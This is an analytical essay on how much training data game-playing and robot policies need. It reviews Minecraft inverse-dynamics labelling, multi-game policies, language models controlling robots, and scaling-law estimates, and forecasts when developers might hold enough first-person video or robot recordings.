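The network that Baker and colleagues trained in 2022 to infer Minecraft players' key presses is called an inverse dynamics model. It differs from a policy in what it can see:

$$\text{policy: } p(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad \text{inverse dynamics model: } p(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, the $o$ terms are video frames, and $T$ is the end of the clip. The policy receives only past frames, so it has to infer what the player is trying to do. The inverse dynamics model also receives later frames, which show what happened next. If the view swings left, the player moved the mouse left, whatever the reason. This task is so much easier that the model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy to reach the same accuracy.

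The team trained the labelling model on 1,962 hours of contractors' play. It predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. The team found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and filtered out unsuitable footage, leaving 70,000 hours for the model to label. Far fewer contractor hours would have been enough, since in a smaller experiment policies improved little when the labelling model trained on more than 100 hours. The team estimated that enough contractor data would cost about $2,000, whereas paying people to record 70,000 hours would have cost millions.

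More video did lead to better play. Policies trained on 5,000 hours or less never built a crafting table, an early step in the game. After further training on recordings of house-building, only the policy pretrained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools, though it was also a larger network. But before the extra training, that policy built only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

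Practice through reinforcement learning made the biggest difference. The team used it to train a policy to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The policy succeeded in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 12% for people. It made the easier iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, compared with 57% for people. Practice worked only because imitation had come first, since a policy that started without the video pretraining earned almost no reward.

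That practice took 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 200,000 hours of play. A hundred robots working ten hours a day would need 200 days to match that, and someone would have to reset the scene after each attempt. This is a serious obstacle to copying the approach in robotics. The labelling method also transfers poorly, because human hand movements don't correspond to robot commands.

### Policies that play many games

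Some players display a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, found 71,000 hours of such video and trained a network to read the controllers. It identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames, but was less accurate for the joysticks. The team kept only passages in which the player was doing something at least half the time, because policies trained on all the video did nothing too often. They released the remaining 40,000 hours, which cover more than 1,000 games. The coverage is uneven, since 15 games with over 1,000 hours each make up more than a third of the collection.

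The team tested the policy on a new game by leaving that game out of pretraining, then training the policy on a limited amount of play from it. In a dungeon game, the pretrained policy completed on average 10% more tasks than one trained from scratch, and in a 3D role-playing game it completed 25% more. These are relative gains, so a 25% improvement might mean going from 40% of tasks to 50%. With 30 hours of play from the role-playing game, pretraining improved results by 52% on combat tasks, 25% on navigation, and only 5% on tasks specific to that game. Pretraining therefore seems to teach skills that games share, and each new game still needs some data of its own.

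*Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) used more than 20,000 hours of play with recorded keys and mouse movements. One problem its developers found could affect any collection of trajectories. Recorded key presses lagged slightly behind the video, so a policy could learn to read an action from its visible effect instead of deciding what to do. They corrected the timing by tracking the mouse cursor.

They also found that more than 90% of actions repeated the previous one, which lets a policy look accurate by copying its last move. Giving repeats less weight in training lowered overall prediction accuracy from 59% to 47%, but raised accuracy on non-repeated actions from 12% to 39%. Success in Minecraft combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%. As with robots, higher average prediction accuracy didn't mean better performance.

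The Game-TARS policy came close to first-time human players in four web games it had never seen, and beat them in two. The comparison used the policy's best score from at least five runs and the best score among at least four people, so it doesn't show how reliable the policy is. The games also paused while the policy decided what to do.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built by training Gemini, its general-purpose model, mostly on recordings of paid players. The agent completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, which was not in its gameplay training. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded on 19% of their first attempts at a sample of these tasks, so the test is hard.

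SIMA 2 also improved without more human recordings. In ASKA, a survival game left out of its training, Gemini scored the agent's attempts from video and the agent trained on the results. After several rounds, it passed Gemini's threshold for success on every task in a fixed set. A robot could use a similar scoring system, but each attempt would take real time and might break something.

| Policy | Training recordings | Source of action labels | Result on games left out of training |
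|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | About 70,000 hours of one game | Inferred from video | Not tested |
| Magne and colleagues | 40,000 hours, over 1,000 games | Controller pictures on screen | 10% and 25% relative gains after training on the new game |
| *Game-TARS* | Over 20,000 hours, up to about 500 games | Recorded keys and mouse | Close to novices in four web games |
| *SIMA 2* | Ten games and research environments | Mostly recorded keys and mouse | Some success in 26 of 50 Minecraft task categories |

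### Did more hours help with new games?

The best evidence that data from one game helps with another comes from Game-TARS. Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding images, text and other computer tasks raised it to 72%. But the training data already included a lot of Minecraft, so this shows that other games help with a game the model has already trained on. The tests on new games compared finished policies with each other, or compared pretraining with no pretraining. None measured how success on new games changes as the hours of pretraining increase, which forecasters need to know.

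Other limits are easier to see. Magne and colleagues' policy receives only a single frame, so it can't plan far ahead. It also can't follow instructions. SIMA 2 still struggles with combat, partly because combat requires quick, precise control. More recordings might help with combat, but they wouldn't give memory to a policy designed without it.

These policies failed after training on tens of thousands of hours of data, a small part of what exists. Baker and colleagues thought they could collect more than a million hours of Minecraft alone. Developers have also spent much less on game-playing policies than on language models, so nobody has really tested whether the policies would still fail with abundant data.

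General Intuition may be the first company to try. It has raised $320 million at a $2.3 billion valuation, according to GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*. It draws on clips from its sister company Medal, where gamers share recordings of their play. i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* reports that the footage runs to hundreds of millions of hours and includes records of which buttons players pressed. If only 1% of 100 million hours had usable records, that would be a million hours, 25 times the NitroGen collection.

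Pim de Witte, who co-founded both companies, argues that inferring actions from video isn't good enough. Baker and colleagues' results suggest that it can be for the early stages of Minecraft, but a labelling model trained on that game wouldn't necessarily work on a racing game. Recorded button presses avoid that problem. But people mostly save clips of their best moments, and a policy also needs to learn the dull parts and how to recover from mistakes. The supply of clips could also shrink, because Medal lets players opt out at any time and then removes their past data.

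### Language models and unfamiliar games

The SIMA Team also tested Gemini without the game training. Across the ten training environments, the smaller version succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger one at 7.0%, even after the team worked hard on the prompts. The team concluded that pretraining on language and images doesn't by itself produce competent play.

That was in 2025, and general models have since become much better at one kind of game. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore, work out the goal and learn how the game responds. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026. Mowshowitz reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up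 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The programmer Simon Willison says this version keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse its earlier work. Better memory therefore raised the same model's score by about 30 points, with no extra training data. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

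These results are strong evidence that a model can learn the rules of a new environment without thousands of hours of recorded play, but they don't show that it could play a fast action game, because ARC-AGI-3 waits for each move. SIMA 2's tests sometimes allowed only three seconds for a task. Testing a current model on SIMA 2's tasks, both in real time and with the game paused between moves, would show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from speed.

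### What the language model actually controls

Robot tests are harder to compare because they differ in how much the language model does. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) varied the model's role in *Claude plays robotics*, a July study from Anthropic. At the lowest level, a model chose each motor command or arm movement. It could also write a program to control the robot, train a controller by reinforcement learning, or supervise a policy that another team had already trained.

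When language models moved a simulated arm directly, the best one completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They succeeded far more often when supervising a pretrained policy called MolmoAct, but every model did worse than MolmoAct did on its own. The models overrode it when they should have left it alone. However, on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete, the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved a significant share.

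When the team gave Mythos Preview a cursor that reported what it was pointing at and how far away that was, the model's success at moving the arm directly rose from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks. This took no new demonstrations, so part of what looks like a lack of motor skill may be trouble judging positions.

The models Berman and colleagues tested are now at least a generation old. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer ones on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and was then tested on ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Five practice episodes are far less experience than the thousands of hours used to train most robot policies.

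The score reflects both the model's decisions and the software that turns them into joint movements. In July, no model could get the same type of humanoid to stand up from the floor, even by writing or training its own controller. Berman and colleagues concluded that frontier models couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. Unless that changed completely in four months, the 61 successes are better evidence of planning than of balance or finger control. Success with a pretrained walking controller isn't trivial, but the controller supplies part of the skill.

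A third test, on a simulated benchmark called RoboColiseum, compared four leading language models with dedicated robot policies. The language models all used the same control software, which gave them depth measurements, a description of the gripper, feedback on their movements and a record of past steps. They beat the dedicated policies at following instructions and understanding space, according to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. But all four did worse than a dedicated policy called Paimon on general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

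The models often failed because of how they handled objects. One recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly after a hint to use the handles. The supporting software mattered too. Without the record of past steps, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same attempt to place it.

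### Less data for planning

Epoch AI expects general-purpose models to play a growing part in understanding a task, deciding where objects belong and tracking progress. The humanoid maker Figure has already connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this. If a language model can do that work, robot recordings only need to cover the individual movements, not every combination of steps in every chore.

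A planner can also notice that a step has failed and order another try, which could save a lot of data. On the S-curves fitted earlier to AgiBot's results, finishing a four-step chore 75% of the time takes 93% success at each step, or 28 million to 500 million hours of robot data. If the robot can retry each step once, the success rate $q$ of a single attempt only has to satisfy

$$\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]^4 = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.74$$

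On the same curves, reaching 74% takes about 0.6 million to 2.3 million hours. The reduction is this large because the last few per cent of reliability require the most data.

This is close to a best case, because it assumes that the planner always notices a failure, that the failure does no damage, and that the second try is as likely to work as the first. Retrying wouldn't help with the 24 test tasks at which AgiBot's policy never succeeded. Berman and colleagues found that newer models were better at recognising when a policy was failing, but often couldn't correct it. Even a much smaller saving would still matter more than most of the improvements in data collection.

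### Fine motor control still needs examples

Language models are slow compared with robots' movements. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models they tested could issue one only every two and a half to five seconds, so they paused the simulator between commands. On RoboColiseum, one set of tests averaged 32.5 minutes with the full software. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, lists delay and unreliability as current limits, though its author expects that both can be overcome.

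Faster models would help, and a language model can already avoid much of the delay by writing a program that runs on the robot. Several of the models kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds this way. Writing a program to ease a key into a lock is much harder, because the right movement depends on small changes in contact that nobody can fully describe in advance.

Developers still mostly teach such skills by demonstration. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. He had underestimated what more demonstrations could do. Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after operators had demonstrated each task hundreds of times.

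Language models might eventually produce the demonstrations. Even a model that succeeds once in 18 attempts could generate many in simulation if the developer kept only the successes. But success in simulation isn't enough, as Dai and colleagues found with the demonstrations GPT-6 Astra programmed.

The strongest evidence that this could change soon is *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies. Two language models now lead its ranking, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. On precision tasks, the leader made no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but its odds then rose 21-fold in three months. Playground also reports that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved and that robots are still slow.

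Three months of fast progress is too little evidence to drop precise handling from an estimate of data needs. A reasonable forecast would assume that general-purpose models can do most of the planning for everyday chores, but that skills that depend on contact still need about as much robot data as before. The second assumption will be wrong if language models start to match dedicated policies on real robots at tasks such as working zips and plugging in cables, without demonstrations of those tasks. The need for robot trajectories could then fall sharply.

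## Combining the estimates and comparing them with text

By about 2031, one developer could plausibly hold enough first-person video to replace the robot recordings that a general policy needs. This date uses the middle of each range in the earlier sections. Reasonable changes to the assumptions move it anywhere from 2027 to 2036, and slower growth in collection would delay it further.

### When data is the binding constraint

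Suppose that a policy's error $L$ depends on its training compute, $C$, and its hours of data, $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$E$ is the error that neither input can remove, and $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that a researcher would fit to experiments. If a unit of compute costs $p_C$ and an hour of data costs $p_D$, the best budget gets the same gain from the last dollar spent on each:

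$$\frac{1}{p_D}\cdot\frac{bB}{D^{b+1}} = \frac{1}{p_C}\cdot\frac{aA}{C^{a+1}}$$

If the left side is larger, the developer should move money from compute to data. Rearranging gives a rule for dividing the budget:

$$\frac{p_D D}{p_C C} = \frac{b\,B/D^{b}}{a\,A/C^{a}}$$

If the exponents are equal and a lack of data causes three times as much of the remaining error as a lack of compute, the developer should spend three times as much on data as on compute.

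Data is the binding constraint when the developer can't get more of it and another dollar's worth would still help more than a dollar of compute. Extra compute then can't push the error below $E + B/D_{\max}^{b}$, where $D_{\max}$ is all the data available. A high price for data makes progress more expensive but doesn't stop it. Doubling that price can at most double the cost of reaching a given error, because the developer could always buy the original mix of data and compute.

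At the latest rate of improvement in AgiBot's results, doubling the data adds about 6.5 percentage points to the success rate. At 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, going from 30,000 to 60,000 hours costs $2.2 to 4.4 million, so each million dollars adds 1.5 to 3 points. Going from one million to two million hours would add the same 6.5 points but cost $74 to 147 million. That is less than a tenth of a point per million dollars, so a developer would have less reason to buy the hours, even though it still could.

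The simple formula works poorly when data is scarce. As Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out, laws of this kind predict infinite error when there is no data and can't represent overfitting. They propose

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{k_1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{k_2}{T^{\beta}} + k_3\frac{N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}$$

where $L_0$ is the error of a model that has learned nothing, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training examples including repeats, and $D$ the number of distinct ones. The terms of $h$ represent a model that is too small, too little training, and overfitting. With unlimited training, the best model size is

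$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\alpha k_1}{\gamma k_3}\,D^{\delta}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\gamma)}$$

and a larger model does worse. A shortage of data therefore limits how large a useful model can be. As data gets more expensive, the best plan shifts towards fewer distinct examples and more passes over them.

The law predicted held-out results better than older laws did in 16 of 18 tests on images, physics and language, but Bryant and Liu didn't test it on robots. Generalist's collection was at least large enough for its bigger models to learn more than its smallest one.

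### Robot compute and language-model compute

Epoch AI estimates that in August 2025 the leading robot manipulation models used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models. The trend line for robot models' training compute had reached roughly $2\times10^{24}$ operations and was rising about 4.5-fold a year.

Most of that compute went into the language and vision models that robot policies build on, which Epoch AI includes in its totals. The largest training effort specific to robots, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, used about $10^{23}$ operations, about 2,000 times less than the frontier. These figures leave out compute for generating data, which can be large. One of NVIDIA's world models took an estimated $3\times10^{24}$ operations. Epoch AI also couldn't estimate the compute behind many robot models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. The comparison is now more than a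 year old.

The companies behind many of the strongest robot models also train much larger models, so they could probably use more compute for robot models if it helped. Epoch AI concludes that scarce data is a key constraint, and says hardware may be another. It bases that conclusion on correspondence with experts and public commentary, not on an experiment that varied data and compute.

Another reason for the low compute is that robot models are small. SemiAnalysis puts most leading ones at 5 to 14 billion parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. A small model is easier to run on a robot, where a slow response can ruin a grasp, so developers might keep their models small even if they had plenty of data.

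Prices give a rough way to check whether more compute is worth buying. If a processor rents for $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of $10^{23}$ operations costs about $140,000. For a developer that already has AgiBot's 30,000 hours of data, doubling a run of that size would be a better use of money than buying more data if it raised success by more than 0.2 to 0.4 points. That is a small gain, so if developers still don't train for longer, extra compute probably adds very little without more data. But Allshire and colleagues got better results from the same recordings by using more compute, and the final run is only part of what developers spend on compute. Nobody has published a curve showing how real-world success rises with compute while the data stays fixed.

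If data is the main limit, easing that limit could lead to unusually fast progress. Epoch AI calls the unused computing capacity a potential compute overhang, because developers could scale up training quickly once they had enough data to make it worthwhile.

### When would the hours arrive?

The time until a developer has enough data is

$$t = T_2 \log_2\!\left(\frac{nR}{S}\right)$$

where $T_2$ is the time the collection takes to double, $n$ the robot hours needed, $R$ the hours of video that replace one robot hour, and $S$ the hours the developer already has. DYNA-2's million hours of first-person video, announced in August 2026, are a convenient starting point. They are among the largest disclosed training sets, and one developer controls them.

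If the need is 100 million hours, as Yao suggested, and an hour of video is as good as an hour of robot data, the collection has to double 6.6 times. It would reach the target in late 2029 if it doubled every six months, or in 2033 if it doubled every year.

| Robot hours needed | Video hours per robot hour | Doubling every six months | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
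| 4 million | 1 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 4 million | 10 | 2029 | 2031 | 2037 |
| 100 million | 1 | 2029 | 2033 | 2039 |
| 100 million | 10 | 2031 | 2036 | 2046 |

The date depends most on the growth rate. Compared with the 2033 case, doubling every six months brings the date forward by 3.3 years, and doubling every two years delays it by 6.6. Lowering the need to 4 million hours brings it forward by 4.6 years, while raising it to 130 million, the top of the estimated range, delays it by about five months. The poor substitution rate delays it by 3.3 years. Doubling the starting collection brings it forward by one year.

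The earliest dates are probably too optimistic. On AgiBot's curves, 75% success takes 0.8 million to 6 million robot hours. If an hour of video were worth an hour of robot data, DYNA-2's training data would already reach the bottom of that range. Yet it scored 53% on average, even with up to 10 hours of robot data for each task. Its tasks may have been harder than AgiBot's, but the score is easier to explain if 75% success takes more than 0.8 million hours, or if an hour of video is worth less than an hour of robot data.

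Collections have grown quickly so far. Ego4D had 3,670 hours of first-person video in 2021, so reaching a million hours in 2026 meant doubling about every seven months. Text datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to a figure that Potter cites, but their developers were mostly collecting text that already existed.

Growth from a small base can also be misleading. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that humanoid production doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, reaching about 16,000 a year. Production of four-legged robots, at 81,000 a year, doubled every ten months, while production of robot arms, at 570,000 a year, took about eight years to double. Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid trend anomalous, partly because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Growth in data collection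 could likewise slow once developers have bought the hours of data that are easiest to get.

More realistically, the collection might double every six months until it reaches 10 million hours, and every year after that. At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the developer needs about 23 million robot hours, and replacing each one takes about three hours of video. That comes to roughly 72 million hours of video, which the developer would have in **early 2031**.

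At 600 to 800 yuan each, these hours would cost $6.4 billion to $8.5 billion. The developer would have to add 36 million hours in the final year, while JD.com and Maxinsights could currently produce about 10 million a year together. Since video collection can expand quickly, the price of ordinary video seems a bigger obstacle than its supply.

Supply is more likely to be the limit for data that only a robot can record. Recording 100 million hours in a year would take 130,000 or more humanoids. In one of Denain and Rivière's scenarios, factories are building them at a rate of 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, so enough could exist within a few years. Finding and training the operators may take longer.

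Robots doing paid work could supply training data. If a tenth of one year's production in that scenario went into varied jobs, those 20,000 robots would record the equivalent of 6 million hours of demonstrations a year. That alone would exceed the lowest estimate of how much is needed, if the developer could use the recordings.

The same calculation isn't possible for games, because without a curve for success on unfamiliar games there is no target number of hours.

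### How the problem differs from text

Faster growth in robot data production would end the shortage sooner, unlike in the text forecast, where growth meant that developers were using up a stock of data more quickly.

| | Text | Robot recordings | Game recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stock | About 100 trillion distinct, good tokens, mostly free | 0.2 to 0.7 million usable hours, mostly made for training | Hundreds of millions of hours of footage, mostly made for fun |
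| Labels | The next word is already there | Present in robot and gripper data, inferred for video | Button records for some clips, inferred for others |
| Format | Similar for every language model | Different bodies, hands and cameras | Similar controls but different rules |
| Access | Mostly public | Mostly private | Public video, but most button records are private |
| Checking an attempt | A program can check mathematics and code | Someone often has to judge the result and reset the scene | The game often gives a score and restarts at once |

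A worldwide total of robot data is less useful than it was for text, because robot companies usually can't train on each other's private recordings. A forecast should therefore track the largest collections that a single developer can use.

The variety of robot bodies may become less of a problem. Participants in an August 2026 panel hosted by the Chinese technology site Huxiu suggested that a wheeled base with a lifting column could handle more than 95% of current tasks. If manufacturers settled on a few such designs, recordings from one company's robot would be more useful to other companies.

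### Which solutions carry over from text?

First-person video has turned out to be useful for training robots, much as ordinary web pages were good training data for language models. This is probably the most important lesson from text that also applies to robots, although video needs much more processing than a web page.

Repeating data helps less, because even a fivefold gain on the world's 0.7 million usable hours would give only 3.5 million, just below the lowest estimate of need. No developer has access to all of those hours. Filtering can improve a collection but also makes it smaller. Synthetic data transfers well for rigid objects, which simulators handle best.

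Reinforcement learning greatly improved language models, and in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects it to do the same for robots. Vedder calls the field "science rich and data poor" because researchers know how much scale matters but have no equivalent of the internet to start from. They can pretrain policies on demonstrations, but people can't keep correcting a robot by hand on every new task until it is reliable. Vedder proposes recreating real situations in a conventional physics simulator, letting the policy practise there, and then returning it to the real robot.

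This seems more likely to work for boxes and drawers than for towels and tight-fitting plugs, which simulators still model poorly. Text had an advantage because a program that checks a proof doesn't have to model friction.

Forecasts that extend current robot trends could also be too slow if general-purpose AI models speed up robotics. The blogger ameliakmichael argues that these models might do so by controlling robots directly, building much better simulations, extracting more from existing video or inventing better training methods. But ameliakmichael also says that robots may need so much real-world data that no model can make up for the shortage, and that coding agents had not yet sped up robotics dramatically when the essay appeared.

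GPT-6 Astra can do simple robot tasks without further training, but this may not support the argument. Vedder writes that Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind to pretrain on both first-person video and teleoperation data. If so, its success shows that a large general model can make good use of such data, not that it can do without it. Forecasters should be careful about treating progress in general models as a substitute for trajectories, since trajectories may be part of the training data.

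### What researchers expect

The best-known debate on the subject took place at ICRA, a large robotics conference, in Atlanta in May 2025. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published it in *Science Robotics* that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the speakers' positions.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for data. Rus said equations work well in controlled settings but can't capture tasks such as folding laundry. In her laboratory, volunteers cook while wearing sensors that record their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure. Tedrake described a robot that learned to core and slice apples. As its demonstrations covered more tasks, the robot began recovering from mistakes in ways engineers had previously needed to program.

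Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued that robotics still needs mathematical models. Kaelbling, of MIT, warned that without them a system may work and then suddenly fail, which is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Billard, of EPFL in Switzerland, said that real data is scarce and the possible situations are endless. Park, of Seoul National University, wanted to build in principles of motion and force, which can also help researchers decide what data to collect. Animesh Garg, of Georgia Tech, favoured combining the two approaches.

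They debated whether data would be enough, which is a different question from whether it will be scarce. Kaelbling's objection would apply even if data were free, while Billard's would weaken if collection became cheap. Park's suggests a way to reduce the need for data, since a robot whose model already includes some physics has less to learn from examples.

Many of the disagreements are about timing. Goldberg, who moderated the debate, accepts that large learned models will eventually produce general-purpose robots but doubts that investors will wait long. Tedrake said that solving robotics "may take decades". In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* (It Can Think), Paxton also predicts that data will eventually solve robotics, but expects robots to collect much of it themselves because people can collect only so much. Paxton credits cheap equipment with starting the current boom. A mobile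 kit with four arms now costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm used to.

Speakers at the Shanghai forum in July 2026 were more optimistic. 董 reports how long each thought it would take to reach a "ChatGPT moment" for robots:

| Speaker | Organisation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yao Maoqing | AgiBot | 2 years |
| Zhao Zihao | Sunday Robotics | Within 3 years |
| Zhang Zhengyou | Tencent | 3 to 5 years |
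| Ma Yecheng | Dyna Robotics | 4 years |
| Ren Zhiyi | Physical Intelligence | 4 to 5 years |
| Xu Danfei | Georgia Tech | 5 years |

Yao's two estimates are hard to reconcile. The total would have to double every three and a half months to grow from one million hours in August 2026 to 100 million by July 2028. Yao was talking about the whole industry, which has more than a million hours. But if paid collection started at 16 million hours a year, the top of the earlier estimate, and doubled yearly, it would add only about 48 to 64 million hours by July 2028. Unless collection grows faster than that, either the need is lower than Yao thinks or the date is too early.

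The other estimates run from 2029 to 2031, which is consistent with the middle of the range calculated above. Nearly all the speakers work for companies that would benefit if investors believed them. Before joining Physical Intelligence, Ren had expected it to take ten years. The change since then could reflect what the company's researchers know or the optimism of people who choose to work there.

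Koetsier (2026), in *Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars*, contrasts Figure's billion-dollar commitment to collecting real-world data with a $32 million bet that this much isn't necessary. At 600 to 800 yuan an hour, a billion dollars would buy about 8.5 to 11 million hours of processed video. That would meet the lowest estimate of need at a good substitution rate but fall far short of the highest.

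### Signs to watch

The most useful thing to watch is how well robots work in places they haven't seen. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, call this kind of transfer the main bottleneck and find that demonstrations rarely test it. Of the six household tasks they assessed, robots had done only laundry folding and tidying with reasonable reliability in new homes. They consider speed less important, since a slow robot can work while its owner is out.

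Better transfer wouldn't by itself show that data was the cause. The signs below would help to separate the explanations.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in new scenes keeps rising at 300,000 hours of robot data | More data still helps | No published experiment is this large |
| Much more compute improves policies with little new data | Compute was the tighter limit | Allshire and colleagues saw some improvement |
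| Buyers offer more for robot recordings but still wait years for them | Supply is too slow | Some Chinese local governments want robot makers to buy back the data |
| A small, varied dataset helps more than many hours from existing sites | Variety is the limit | 方 reports that many robot models lack varied training data |
| Robots fold unfamiliar clothes after training only in simulation | Simulation can replace more real data | Most successes involve rigid objects |
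| General models work zips and plug in cables on real robots without demonstrations | The need for trajectories is falling | Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved |

The prices of different kinds of data would also be informative, because an average price could hide a shortage of one kind. If ordinary housework footage gets cheaper while recordings of cable assembly get more expensive, developers have enough hours of data overall but too few of the kind they need.

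### Common errors in these forecasts

- **Converting text into hours and calling the result a need.** Peng Pai, a co-founder of the robotics company Cowa, told the Huxiu panel that many of the industry's targets come from past experience or from language-model token counts, and that nobody can yet verify or disprove them. An experiment that varies the data and measures success gives a much better estimate.
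- **Comparing different units.** The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) sets the trillions of tokens behind language models against robot episodes. One towel fold is a single episode but can be 160 or 8,400 action tokens. Published estimates of the gap range from Yao's "more than 10,000 times" to the 100 million times that the Chinese business outlet Yicai gives as a possible upper figure.
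- **Treating every hour as equally useful.** Peng gave the example of a robot driving 100 kilometres along an almost empty road and learning close to nothing, while a single plastic bag at a busy market junction exposes a disagreement between its sensors.
- **Extending today's growth rate indefinitely.** A constant rate of collection produces Goldberg's 100,000 years. Continuing a six-month doubling time from one million hours produces a trillion hours in ten years, or about 125 hours of video for every person alive.
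- **Assuming that useful robots arrive as soon as the data does.** Developers still have to train and test the policies, and manufacturers have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West.
- **Ignoring what the forecaster sells.** The founders of Dexory, a warehouse-robot company, told Lichtenberg that physical AI is far behind chatbots because it lacks data. Dexory sells data that its robots collect. They may well be right about the shortage, but their data tracks pallets and wouldn't teach a robot to fold a towel.
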